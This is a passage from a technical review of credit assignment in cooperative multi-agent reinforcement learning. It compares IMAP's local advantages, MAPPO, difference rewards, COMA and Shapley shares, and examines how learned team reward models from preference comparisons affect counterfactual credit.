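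Lee and colleagues then compared a fully centralised critic, stabilised non-linear mixing, VDN and fully separate critics in 16,384 training runs. Non-linear mixing came first or second in 17 of 24 configurations. If the four methods were equally good, each would be expected to do so in 12, so the advantage is real but moderate. In StarCraft, the methods performed about equally on SMACv1, but non-linear mixing did better on the two SMACv2 tasks. Adding it to OMIGA, the algorithm in Bui and colleagues' two-stage baseline, did not worsen results on good SMACv1 data and improved them on medium-quality data.

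These results weaken the general claim that offline learning needs linear mixing. They don't settle whether learning from preferences needs it, because Lee and colleagues trained on a numerical reward at every step. O-MAPL gets one answer per pair of whole trajectories, and 2,000 such answers constrain a flexible mixing network much less. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the non-linear interactions between agents in their benchmarks are fairly weak, so the experiments may understate what non-linear mixing can do on tasks like the heavy box.

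O-MAPL can't simply copy this normalisation, which works because rescaling a squared error doesn't move its minimum. In the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of the values affects the predicted preferences. Dividing the values by 4 would reduce a difference of 1.2 between two totals to 0.3, and the predicted probability that the trajectory with the higher total is preferred would fall from 77% to 57%. A stable non-linear version of O-MAPL would have to control the size of the updates without rescaling the values inside the preference model.

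One of Lee and colleagues' results does support O-MAPL's design. Whichever value function they used, weighted imitation gave more reliable policies than maximising the value directly with a penalty for leaving the data. Direct maximisation sometimes chose actions outside the recordings, and a small deviation by one agent could ruin the team's coordination. But their version of weighted imitation computes the weight from each agent's own local values, so an idle robot doesn't automatically get the same weight as a teammate that did the work.

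## Giving each agent its own advantage signal

Imitating recordings suits a team that can learn only from old data, but a team that can keep acting while it trains usually learns by policy gradient, which makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*. The advantage at a single step is the value of the action minus the value of the situation, $A(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - V(s)$.

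Algorithms estimate the advantage from the reward and a *critic*, a network that predicts the team's future reward from the full state. A single step gives the estimate

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the reward is 0.76, the critic values both states at 4.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $\delta_t$ is $0.76 + 3.6 - 4.0 = 0.36$. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) adds the estimates from later steps with shrinking weights:

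$$\hat A_t = \sum_{\ell \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^\ell\, \delta_{t+\ell}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm relies on the critic for everything after the first step. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses the rewards that actually followed. A common choice is $\lambda = 0.95$, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ makes each weight about 6% smaller than the one before.

MAPPO, the standard multi-agent version of the PPO algorithm, gives this one number to every agent. PPO limits how far a policy moves in one round by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If robot 2 stood still with probability 0.5 and the advantage was positive, a clipping width of 0.2 removes any incentive to raise that probability above 0.6. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) describes MAPPO as pairing a team-level advantage with a separate ratio for each agent. IPPO, an older alternative,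 gives each agent its own advantage as well as its own ratio.

MAPPO's signal is finer than MAGRPO's because it changes from step to step instead of staying the same for a whole attempt. But if robot 1 delivers a box while robot 2 stands still, MAPPO gives both actions the same signal, +0.36.

### How IMAP builds a local advantage

IMAP tries to replace that shared number. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) describes it as a loop. The team plays complete episodes, and the algorithm compares them by their final outcomes, ranking wins above losses. It fits local values to the comparisons, turns those values into rewards and improves the policies, and then the team plays again.

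This version uses no outside judge. The first version was also tested with preference labels from a language model, and in principle a person could supply them, since the later steps don't depend on the labels' source.

The reward model resembles O-MAPL's, with local values $q_i(o_i, a_i)$ and $v_i(o_i)$ for each agent. But IMAP has one fixed weight $\alpha_i$ per agent, where O-MAPL computes weights from the situation. The weights are positive and sum to one, and there is no offset that could absorb the team's value. Applying the inverse soft Bellman relation to each agent separately gives a local reward, and the weighted sum gives the team's:

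$$r_i = q_i(o_i, a_i) - \gamma\, v_i(o_i'), \qquad \hat R = \sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i,$$

where $o_i'$ is what agent $i$ observes next.

IMAP then computes two kinds of advantage. The critic learns to predict the team reward $\hat R$. Each actor gets a local advantage, which replaces the team reward in $\delta_t$ with the agent's own reward and keeps the critic's values:

$$\delta^L_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A^L_{i,t} = \sum_{\ell \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^\ell\, \delta^L_{i,t+\ell}.$$

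The actor's update uses $\alpha_i \hat A^L_{i,t}$ with PPO's usual clipping. For the step in which robot 1 delivers a box and robot 2 stands still, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$, the calculation could look like this:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Value of the action | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Value of the next observation | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reward | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.76 |
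| Critic's terms, $0.9 \times 4.0 - 4.0$ | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Advantage | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| Training signal in MAPPO | 0.36 | 0.36 | |
| Training signal in IMAP | 0.60 | −0.24 | |

MAPPO would increase the probability of standing still, whereas IMAP reduces it. The two signals in the last row add up to the team's advantage of 0.36, so IMAP has divided that advantage between the robots.

### When the local advantages add up

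That sum is correct only because the weights add up to one. Each local advantage contains a full copy of the critic's terms, which total −0.4 in the example. A plain sum of the two local advantages would count these terms twice, and a weighted sum multiplies them by the sum of the weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.6, the team's advantage would be $1.14 - 0.4 = 0.74$, but the weighted local advantages would add up to $1.14 - 1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.54$.

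This is the mistake in Proposition 5.1 of the first version, which related the local advantages to the global one without requiring the weights to sum to one. As printed there, the identity doesn't hold. The revision normalises the weights, and then

$$\hat A^G_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat A^L_{i,t}$$

is exact for every sample and every $\lambda$, provided both sides treat the ends of episodes in the same way.

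The corrected identity is still a weak guarantee. Each agent multiplies its own signal by the gradient of its own policy, so two sets of signals with the same sum can train the agents in different directions. For example, swapping robot 1's −0.24 and robot 2's 0.60 would still satisfy the equation.

Bui and colleagues prove a stronger result for episodes in which each agent makes a single decision. The local and shared advantages then give the same expected gradient before clipping. Because the agents choose independently given the state, the part of the shared advantage that comes from robot 2's action only adds noise to robot 1's update, and the local advantage leaves it out. The local update needs the weight $\alpha_i$ because robot $i$'s reward has that weight in the team's total. The shared advantage already includes this weight, so applying it again would wrongly square it.

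Leaving out the teammates' rewards doesn't guarantee less noise overall. The local advantage compares robot 2's reward with the critic's value for the team rather than with robot 2's own usual value $v_2$. If robot 2's rewards are usually far below the team's, nearly all its advantages will be negative, even for good actions. With $\lambda = 1$, this doesn't bias the updates, but it makes them noisier.

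### Credit for helping a teammate

Over a longer episode, one agent's action can change the rewards available to its teammates. Suppose robot 1 can clear an aisle, which would let robot 2 through some steps later and raise robot 2's local reward by 2. Robot 1's own local rewards are the same either way. With equal weights and no discounting, clearing the aisle raises the team's learned return by 1.

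With $\lambda = 1$, the shared advantage is 1 higher when robot 1 clears the aisle, but the local advantage doesn't change. In the local advantage, the critic's later values cancel, leaving only robot 1's own rewards and a baseline, so robot 1 gets no credit for helping.

With $\lambda = 0.95$, robot 1 gets some credit through the critic. An accurate critic raises its estimate by 1 as soon as the aisle is clear, and robot 1's local advantage includes that rise. When robot 2 collects the reward $d$ steps later, the estimate falls again, and the advantage includes this fall with a weight of $0.95^d$. The net credit is $1 - 0.95^d$, so robot 1 gets less credit the sooner robot 2 collects the reward. The credit is 0.05 after one step, 0.40 after ten and 0.92 after fifty, and robot 1's weight of 0.5 halves these figures.

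There is another route by which IMAP could credit robot 1. An action value is supposed to include later consequences, so the reward model could give clearing the aisle a high $q_1$. Whether it does depends on how well the local values fit together. Robot 2's total learned reward over an episode works out as

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_{2,t} = v_2(o_{2,0}) + \sum_t \gamma^t \big[ q_2(o_{2,t}, a_{2,t}) - v_2(o_{2,t}) \big].$$

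If $v_2$ equals the average of $q_2$ under robot 2's current policy, the terms in brackets average to zero in every state, so robot 1's earlier choices can't change robot 2's expected total. Any effect those choices have on the learned return must appear in $q_1$, where it trains robot 1. The aisle example breaks this condition because $q_2$ rises when the aisle is clear but $v_2$ doesn't.

Bui and colleagues call the difference between the average of $q_i$ and $v_i$ the *compatibility error*. A constant error is harmless. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest amount by which any agent's error varies between states at the same step, the local update $g_L$ and the gradient of the learned team return satisfy

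$$\lVert g_L - \nabla J_{\hat R} \rVert \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^t$$

for $\lambda = 1$ and episodes of $H$ steps. The norm measures the error relative to how much a change in the parameters changes the agents' behaviour. The bound contains no factor for the number of agents, but it grows with the length of the episode. For 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about $19\varepsilon$.

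This theorem replaces Proposition 5.2 from the first version, and it allows a large failure. In the example that shows the bound can't be improved, agent 1 makes the only decision that affects the outcome, but the effect of that decision on the learned reward appears entirely in agent 2's values, so agent 1's local update is exactly zero. An agent therefore does not automatically get credit for an action that raises a teammate's later local reward.

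IMAP's training also doesn't force the compatibility errors to be small. The algorithm fits the weighted team value $V_{\text{tot}}$ to a soft maximum of $Q_{\text{tot}}$, using actions from stored episodes, so an error in robot 1's values can cancel an error in robot 2's. Even a perfect fit to the soft maximum wouldn't make each $v_i$ equal to the average of $q_i$ under the current policy.

### The same team reward, opposite advice

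The judge's answers can't rule out shifts of reward between agents, and Bui and colleagues tested how much such shifts matter for training. They used small tasks where they could calculate every outcome exactly. Four agents each made one yes-or-no choice, and the rule for team success varied by task. For example, one task required all four agents to say yes, while another required both agents in at least one of two pairs to say yes.

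They trained 20 reward models on these tasks and evaluated each under three fixed policies. In all 60 cases, the local update at the end of training pointed in a direction that would raise the team's true chance of success. Then they shifted the agents' values by amounts that cancelled in the team total. The table gives the number of cases in which the update would now lower the chance of success:

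| Size of shift, relative to the range of the original values | Harmful updates, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| −2 to 0.5 | 0 at every size |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 59 |
| 4 | 60 |

The team reward was identical in every row, so checking it against the judge's answers could not reveal the problem. However, the harmful shifts were large and the researchers chose them by hand. Ordinary training didn't produce one in these experiments, which is encouraging, but the training data included every possible combination of choices, and real datasets don't.

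The theory was much less helpful for recognising correct updates. Bui and colleagues derived a test that guarantees a useful update when the errors are small enough compared with the available signal. Its requirements were so strict that it certified only 6 of the 60 correct updates, even with access to the true gradient.

The available signal can be small even when the values are perfect. For the heavy box, one robot's lifting matters only if the other lifts too. Bui and colleagues measure the signal as the variance in the team's chance of success due to each agent's own choice, summed over agents. If each robot lifts half the time, the total is 0.125. If each lifts a tenth of the time, it is 0.0018, about 70 times smaller. They prove a minimum for this signal in tasks built from "all of these" and "any of these" conditions in which each agent appears once. The minimum depends on how many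 agents must act together and how often they try, but not on team size. It doesn't cover the XOR game, where an agent's own choice can carry no signal.

### Including the teammates an agent affects

Shared and purely local rewards are the two ends of a range. Zhao and Li describe each method by two matrices, one showing whose rewards enter each agent's advantage and the other showing whose probability ratios enter its update. They prove that the expected objective depends only on the product of the two matrices. Including a teammate's probability ratio in an agent's update can therefore have the same expected effect as including the teammate's rewards in the agent's advantage.

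They recommend that each agent's advantage include the rewards of the neighbours it affects, while its ratio covers only its own action. One practical reason is that a product of ratios quickly moves away from 1. If ten agents each make their action 5% more likely, the joint ratio is 1.63, far above PPO's usual limit of 1.2.

In the warehouse, robot 1's advantage would include robot 2's weighted reward when they share an aisle, so robot 1 gets the missing credit for clearing it. It would leave out a robot at the far end of the building, whose boxes would only add noise. Zhao and Li support the rule with four synthetic games and a large traffic-signal task, where the designer can often tell which agents affect which others. With a reward model learned from comparisons, someone still has to choose the neighbours, and adding the local rewards together can help only if they are roughly right.

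### Local against shared advantages in StarCraft

The main experiments use nine SMACv2 battles, in which the team learns only whether it won or lost. Bui and colleagues trained every method for 10 million steps with five random seeds. They tested the policies on 32 episodes at regular intervals and averaged the last five tests. The most relevant comparison is between two versions of IMAP that have the same design of reward model, one with a shared advantage and one with local advantages. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard deviations across seeds for these two versions:

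| Battle | MAPPO on win or loss | Direct reward model, shared | IMAP, shared | IMAP, local | Local minus shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss 5 vs 5 | 0.00 | 26.97 | 43.52 ± 2.21 | 44.00 ± 3.16 | 0.48 |
| Protoss 10 vs 10 | 0.00 | 21.38 | 31.71 ± 2.19 | 33.64 ± 2.78 | 1.93 |
| Protoss 10 vs 11 | 0.00 | 15.67 | 22.01 ± 3.75 | 23.08 ± 3.99 | 1.07 |
| Terran 5 vs 5 | 31.96 | 38.11 | 45.26 ± 2.15 | 46.84 ± 2.93 | 1.58 |
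| Terran 10 vs 10 | 23.12 | 28.22 | 36.23 ± 3.26 | 38.18 ± 2.82 | 1.95 |
| Terran 10 vs 11 | 0.00 | 14.72 | 17.46 ± 4.25 | 19.71 ± 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Zerg 5 vs 5 | 18.45 | 25.80 | 38.48 ± 5.48 | 42.14 ± 3.44 | 3.66 |
| Zerg 10 vs 10 | 10.40 | 20.98 | 26.15 ± 1.51 | 27.78 ± 3.65 | 1.63 |
| Zerg 10 vs 11 | 4.63 | 8.73 | 14.42 ± 2.80 | 17.24 ± 1.77 | 2.82 |

Most of the improvement comes from the learned reward rather than from giving each agent its own advantage signal. Plain MAPPO has an average win rate of 9.8% over the nine battles. Learning a step-by-step reward from the comparisons raises this to 22.3%, and building that reward from local values raises it to 30.6%. Local advantages add only 1.9 points.

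All nine gaps favour the local version, and the average gap is almost three times its standard error, so the effect is probably real, though small. No single gap is convincing alone, since each is less than twice its standard error. If less noise from teammates were the whole explanation, the gap should be larger in larger teams. But in percentage points the average gap is the same, 1.9, for teams of five and teams of ten, although the larger teams start from lower win rates.

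The second step, from 22.3% to 30.6%, again shows that the accuracy of a team reward is a poor predictor of training results. On Protoss 5 vs 5, IMAP's reward model ranked 85.7% of new pairs correctly and the direct one 84.1%, but the teams trained on them won 43.5% and 27.0% of their battles, respectively.

### Larger gains in simulated robots

The continuous-control tasks come from Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The learner sees only the total return when the episode ends.

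| Task | Agents | IMAP, shared | IMAP, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 296 ± 28 | 361 ± 16 |
| Reacher | 2 | −317 ± 68 | −182 ± 13 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 3,329 ± 286 | 3,854 ± 359 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 31.9 ± 1.2 | 34.0 ± 1.0 |

These gaps are between 2.5 and 4.5 times their standard errors, so the evidence for local advantages is much stronger here. This may be because IMAP learns a single weight for each agent. In a hopping robot, agent 2 always controls the same joint, so a fixed weight can reflect how much that joint matters. But SMACv2 draws new unit types for each battle, so agent 2 may be a different kind of unit each time. Another possible reason is that the StarCraft agents share one policy network, while the robot's agents have separate ones. Bui and colleagues did not test either explanation.

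They also compared IMAP with *TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025), which splits a delayed team reward across agents and time steps. On three tasks in SMACLite, a lightweight imitation of the StarCraft benchmark, IMAP scored 13.6 against TAR2's 13.2, 10.0 against 9.6, and 19.8 against 19.9. All three differences are smaller than one standard deviation, so IMAP's way of dividing the reward has no clear advantage over its closest rival in these results.

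### What else differs between the two versions

In the ablation, switching to local advantages improves the trained team. The switch also changes several other things, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents received more accurate credit.

Each version collects its own episodes, so a slightly better team produces different wins and losses. Training on these gives a different reward model, which then shapes the next round of play. By the end, the two versions have different rewards, even though they started with the same design.

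The updates also differ in size. In a team of five with equal weights, IMAP multiplies each local advantage by 0.2, while the shared version uses the full advantage. The expected gradients agree for a single decision, but the random variation around them differs. This can change the balance between the advantage term and the *entropy bonus*, which keeps the agents exploring, and how often the algorithm clips an update. There is also some doubt about which formula produced the results, because Bui and colleagues say the local version is the original configuration, from before they corrected the weights.

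Two easy tests would separate these explanations. Researchers could freeze a StarCraft team and its reward model, compute both updates from the same episodes, and check which one raises the win rate more. Bui and colleagues made exact comparisons of this kind only in toy tasks. The second test would be to train a team in which every agent gets a randomly chosen teammate's local advantage. If that team did as well as IMAP, the benefit couldn't have come from matching credit to the right agent.

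## Computing counterfactual and difference rewards from a learned team reward

IMAP's local advantages depend on how the reward model divides the team's reward among the agents, which the judge's comparisons don't determine. Counterfactual methods don't need this division. They change one agent's action and credit the agent with the resulting change in the learned team reward, so moving reward from one agent's share to another's doesn't affect the credit. However, the learned team reward has to be accurate for joint actions that the team may never have taken.

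### The difference reward

Agent $i$'s difference reward is

$$D_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $c_i$ is a default action, such as standing still. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the idea in the late 1990s. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls its version the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

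Suppose robot 2's action is fixed, and the team reward is 3.0 if robot 1 carries a box, 2.4 if it sorts boxes and 2.2 if it stands still. With standing still as the default, robot 1's difference reward is 0.8 for carrying and 0.2 for sorting. These differ by 0.6, just as the team rewards do, because the 2.2 subtracted from each doesn't depend on what robot 1 actually did. Any change in robot 1's action that raises its difference reward therefore raises the team reward by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call a per-agent reward *factored* if it ranks the agent's actions as the team reward does. The difference reward is factored whatever the default action.

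The shared team reward is factored too, but it contains noise from teammates' work, which the subtraction can remove. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 faulty measuring devices, each with an agent that decided whether to include the device's reading in an average. Agents trained on the shared reward had trouble learning, while those trained on a kind of difference reward did best. With 1,000 devices, the difference-reward agents outperformed a simple greedy search by a factor of twenty.

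The guarantee covers a single step. Over a longer episode, difference rewards, like IMAP's local advantages, can miss help whose benefit comes later. When robot 1 clears the aisle for robot 2, the team gets no reward yet, so robot 1's difference reward is 0. When robot 2 later delivers an extra box, the aisle is already clear, so robot 1's action at that moment doesn't change the team reward and robot 1's difference reward is again 0.

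*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) adds up an agent's difference rewards over all later steps and states that the expected update equals the one from the shared reward. The aisle is a counterexample to this claim. The proof treats the terms subtracted at later steps as independent of the agent's current action, but that action affects which states the team reaches.

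### COMA's counterfactual baseline

The default action can be hard to choose. Standing still in a narrow aisle, for example, blocks the other robot, so almost anything else robot 1 does would look good in comparison. Tumer and Wolpert's *aristocrat utility* avoids the choice by subtracting the average team reward over the actions the agent might have taken.

COMA, the method that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, applies this idea to action values instead of rewards:

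$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the team value over agent $i$'s possible actions, weighting each by its probability under the current policy. If robot 1 carries with probability 0.75 and waits with probability 0.25, and the team values of these actions are 5 and 3, the baseline is 4.5. Carrying then gets an advantage of +0.5 and waiting gets −1.5. Because the baseline doesn't depend on the action robot 1 picked, it doesn't change the expected gradient. $Q$ includes later rewards, so robot 1 does get credit for clearing the aisle.

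COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as input and gives one value for each of agent $i$'s actions, so a single pass through the network provides everything in the formula. Foerster and colleagues tested the method in four small StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method. Their most informative control used the same kind of critic but subtracted an ordinary state value. COMA's average win rates were 87%, 81%, 82% and 47%, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% for the control, so the counterfactual baseline added about 7 percentage points on average. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that COMA's critic is incorrect because it depends on the state instead of the agents' histories.

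### Shapley shares

Difference rewards are not shares of a total, and they can add up to more or less than the team earned. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, does divide the total. Let $v(C)$ be the team's reward when the agents in group $C$ take their actual actions and all the others take their defaults. With $n$ agents in the full team $N$, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\, \big[ v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \big].$$

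The weights correspond to switching the agents from their defaults to their actual actions one at a time, in random order. Agent $i$'s share is the average rise in the team's reward when agent $i$ switches. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard characterisation of the Shapley value as the only rule under which the shares add up to the total gain, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never changes the reward gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game.

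Those properties don't make the Shapley share a good training signal. Suppose robot 2 is trying to lift a heavy box. Robot 1 can help, which earns the team 1.5 if robot 2 is lifting and 0 otherwise, or it can carry a light box, which earns 1 either way. If robot 1 does nothing, the team earns 0. The difference reward is 1.5 for helping and 1 for carrying the light box, so it correctly favours helping. But the Shapley share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) = 0.75$ for helping and 1 for the light box, so it favours the light box. This happens because half of robot 1's share depends on what the team would earn if robot 2 were idle, even though robot 2 is lifting.

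The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, because a team of ten has 1,024 possible groups. Researchers usually sample some of the orders in which agents could join the team, or simplify further. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) sets out the Shapley formula for teams of language models, but it credits each worker agent with a difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score with that agent masked. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared equal division, difference rewards and approximate Shapley shares on medical cases, and recommends difference rewards as the default. There, Shapley shares tended to reward messages that helped the team agree but had little effect on the decisive reasoning steps.

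### From comparisons to counterfactual credit

All three kinds of credit can use a reward model $\hat r(s, \mathbf{a})$ that researchers have fitted to team-level comparisons:

1. Fit a team reward in which the agents can interact. If the model is a sum of separate per-agent rewards, the difference reward reduces to $\hat r_i(o_i, a_i) - \hat r_i(o_i, c_i)$, which is the model's own reward for agent $i$ minus a baseline, and the counterfactual adds nothing.

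2. Let the team act, and store the state and the joint action at each step.

3. For difference rewards, score the actual joint action and $n$ edited versions, each with one agent's action replaced by its default. For the aristocrat utility, score every alternative action of each agent and average the scores using the policy's probabilities. For COMA, first train a critic $Q$ on the learned rewards, then average the critic's values in the same way. For Shapley shares, start with every agent at its default, switch the agents to their actual actions in random order, record each rise in the score, and average over many orders.

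4. Use agent $i$'s result in place of the shared signal when updating agent $i$'s policy. Difference rewards, aristocrat utilities and Shapley shares describe single steps, so they still need adding up over time or a critic.

Both terms of a subtraction should come from the same model, so that the constant that comparisons leave undetermined cancels.

Editing actions is harder when the reward model scores whole recordings. If we replace robot 2's actions with standing still but change nothing else in the recording, the boxes still move to the shelf with nobody carrying them. A model that counts boxes on the shelf will give both recordings the same score, so robot 2 gets no credit. Scoring single steps avoids impossible recordings, but it depends on how the model divides reward over time, which the comparisons may not determine. For example, a model that rewards only deliveries gives a robot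 no credit for picking up a box.

### Two switches

This example shows how the methods differ and how a wrong model leads them to assign the wrong credit. Two agents each have a switch, as in the Two-Switch experiment in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*. The team earns 1 if a door opens and 0 otherwise, and the default action is not pressing. In each case below, both agents press and the door opens. The middle columns give the model's team reward for each combination of actions except pressing neither switch, which always gets 0.

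| Case | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Difference rewards (agent 1, agent 2) | Shapley shares (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door needs both switches | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Either switch opens the door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The door needs both, but the model is wrong about agent 2 alone | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.05, 0.95 |

When the door needs both switches, removing either press loses the whole reward, so each agent's difference reward is 1 and the two sum to 2. Agent 1's Shapley share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5$.

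If either switch opens the door and both agents press, neither press changes the outcome, so both difference rewards are 0. This is correct advice for one agent whose teammate is certain to press, but if both agents follow it and stop pressing, the door stays shut. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, giving each agent 0.5. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) is therefore mistaken in arguing that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no Shapley credit, which is a property of difference rewards instead.

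In the last case, the training data contain runs in which both agents press and runs in which neither does, but none in which agent 2 presses alone. The comparisons don't constrain the model's score for that combination, and the network happens to give it 0.9. The model still predicts every preference in its data as well as a correct model would, but agent 1's difference reward falls from 1 to 0.1, and its Shapley share from 0.5 to 0.05. If agent 1 presses half the time, its COMA-style advantage for this single decision also falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

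The error comes from the learned reward model, not the subtraction. If both agents trained on the shared learned reward, agent 1 would have the same weak reason to press, because when agent 2 presses, the model gives 1 if agent 1 also presses and 0.9 if it doesn't. But the shared reward uses the wrong score only when agent 2 actually presses alone, and a researcher could then show that run to the judge. The difference reward uses the wrong score every time both agents press. With a fixed set of recordings that never show agent 2 pressing alone, the shared reward would never use that score.

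### Scores for rare joint actions

Counterfactual credit depends on the reward model's scores for combinations of active and idle agents that are rare in the preference data. Suppose each of ten agents is active 95% of the time, independently. When the whole team is active, agent 1's difference reward uses the model's score for the combination in which only agent 1 is idle, which occurs in about 3% of steps. Agent 1's Shapley share gives only a tenth of its weight to this comparison between the full team and the team without agent 1. The rest goes to comparisons among smaller groups, many of which are much rarer. For example, a particular five agents are active while the other five are idle about once in four million steps.

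Small errors in the total also matter more in large teams. If ten agents contribute 1 each, a 5% error in the team's total is half of one agent's contribution. Errors that affect both terms of the difference equally cancel, but errors on unfamiliar joint actions mainly affect the subtracted counterfactual term.

Castellini and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence, although their reward network learned from numerical rewards rather than comparisons. In one task, rovers on a grid spread out to cover landmarks. The team always learned well with exact difference rewards. A team of three did equally well with rewards from the network, but larger teams did worse. The network's errors on randomly sampled states and joint actions also grew with team size. In a second task, where predators chase a single prey, those errors stayed low and the learned reward worked almost as well as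 the exact one. The reward network outperformed COMA in both tasks, probably because fitting a reward is an ordinary regression problem, while a critic's training targets change as the critic does.

They also added noise to the rewards used in the subtracted term. Symmetric noise did little harm because it averaged out. Replacing some rewards with zero did much more harm, especially in the rover task. A wrong score for an unseen joint action is more like the second kind of error, since the model gives the same 0.9 every time and the error doesn't average out.

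Their method takes the first term from the environment and uses the network only for the second, which gives it some protection against errors in the network. If agent 1 fails to press in the faulty two-switch case, the observed reward is 0 and its credit is $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$, compared with 0.1 for pressing. The gap is still 1, so the wrong score adds noise but doesn't change how strongly pressing is favored. A team that trains only on preferences lacks this protection because it has no observed reward to use as the first term.

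*Choosing a familiar default* is the easiest remedy. Any fixed default keeps the single-step incentives aligned, so we can pick one that occurs often in the recordings, such as walking an empty route instead of freezing in the aisle. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides credit among the actions in a trajectory, draws its replacement actions from a baseline policy. Averaging over the agent's current policy also gives little weight to rare actions, but this doesn't help in the two-switch example. If agent 1 presses 95% of the time, its correct advantage for pressing is 0.05 and the faulty model gives 0.005, still a tenth of the correct value.

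An ensemble can show where the data leave the learned reward uncertain. Suppose we train five reward models from different starting weights, and they score agent 2 pressing alone at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. They agree about the combinations in the data, so this disagreement is a sign that agent 1's credit is unreliable. We should compute the difference within each model before comparing models, because each model adds its own arbitrary constant to its rewards. We should then record agent 2 pressing alone and ask the judge to compare that run with one in which both agents press. If the true rewards are 0 for agent 2 alone and 1 for both, about 73% of answers should favor the run with both, while the faulty model predicts 52%. A hundred answers would usually be enough to tell these apart. Agreement within the ensemble is weaker evidence that the credit is reliable, since similar networks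 can make the same mistake.

*Pessimism* means lowering the score of unfamiliar joint actions. Lowering only the score for agent 2 acting alone raises agent 1's credit, because we subtract that score. Lowering agent 1's credit directly penalises it for having a teammate whose solo behaviour is unfamiliar. A consistent approach is to make the team reward pessimistic first and then use it in both terms. For the five models above, the score for agent 2 acting alone has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.09, so agent 1's credit is 0.91. Agent 1's incentives then match those of a team that avoids unfamiliar combinations. If either switch would open the door, this credit is far too high, and we can discover that only from a new comparison.

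### Running the counterfactual instead of predicting it

With a simulator, we can run the team without the agent's action instead of relying on the model's estimate. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) does this in a simulated fire. It replays one step without the suppression that a given agent applied, and uses the change in the team's reward to train that agent with MAPPO. This requires an extra simulation for each agent and a simulator that can return to the same state. Foerster and colleagues used a learned critic partly because StarCraft didn't allow this.

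Teams of language models are easier to re-run, since much of their state is text. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a method called CCPO to train a pair of models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out reasoning, which a Solver reads before answering. The pair attempts each problem four times, and the Solver then answers four more times without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's raw credit for an attempt is the joint score minus the score of one of these solo answers. The method restores only the original problem and re-runs only the Solver, so the models write 12 messages per problem instead of 8. The Solver has no matching credit, because removing it leaves no answer, so it trains on a blend of the joint and solo scores.

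This credit is zero when the Thinker's text made no difference to the score, which is meant to protect against free-riding. But it is a poor guide to which of the Thinker's texts was best. Suppose all four texts lead to correct answers, and the Solver alone scores 1, 0, 1 and 0. The Thinker's credits are then 0, 1, 0 and 1, so training favours the second and fourth texts only because of luck in unrelated solo attempts. Subtracting the average solo score instead would remove this noise, but the training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem with each other, so the average would cancel and leave the Thinker with the same signal as the shared reward. Li and colleagues prove that their baseline can reduce noise, but only relative to using no baseline at all.

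The measured gains are correspondingly small. With GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models, CCPO beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, across four base models. Over all the benchmarks, it beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. With another algorithm, GSPO, it did better in 7 of 15 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 3. Each result comes from one training run, and CCPO used more computation, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

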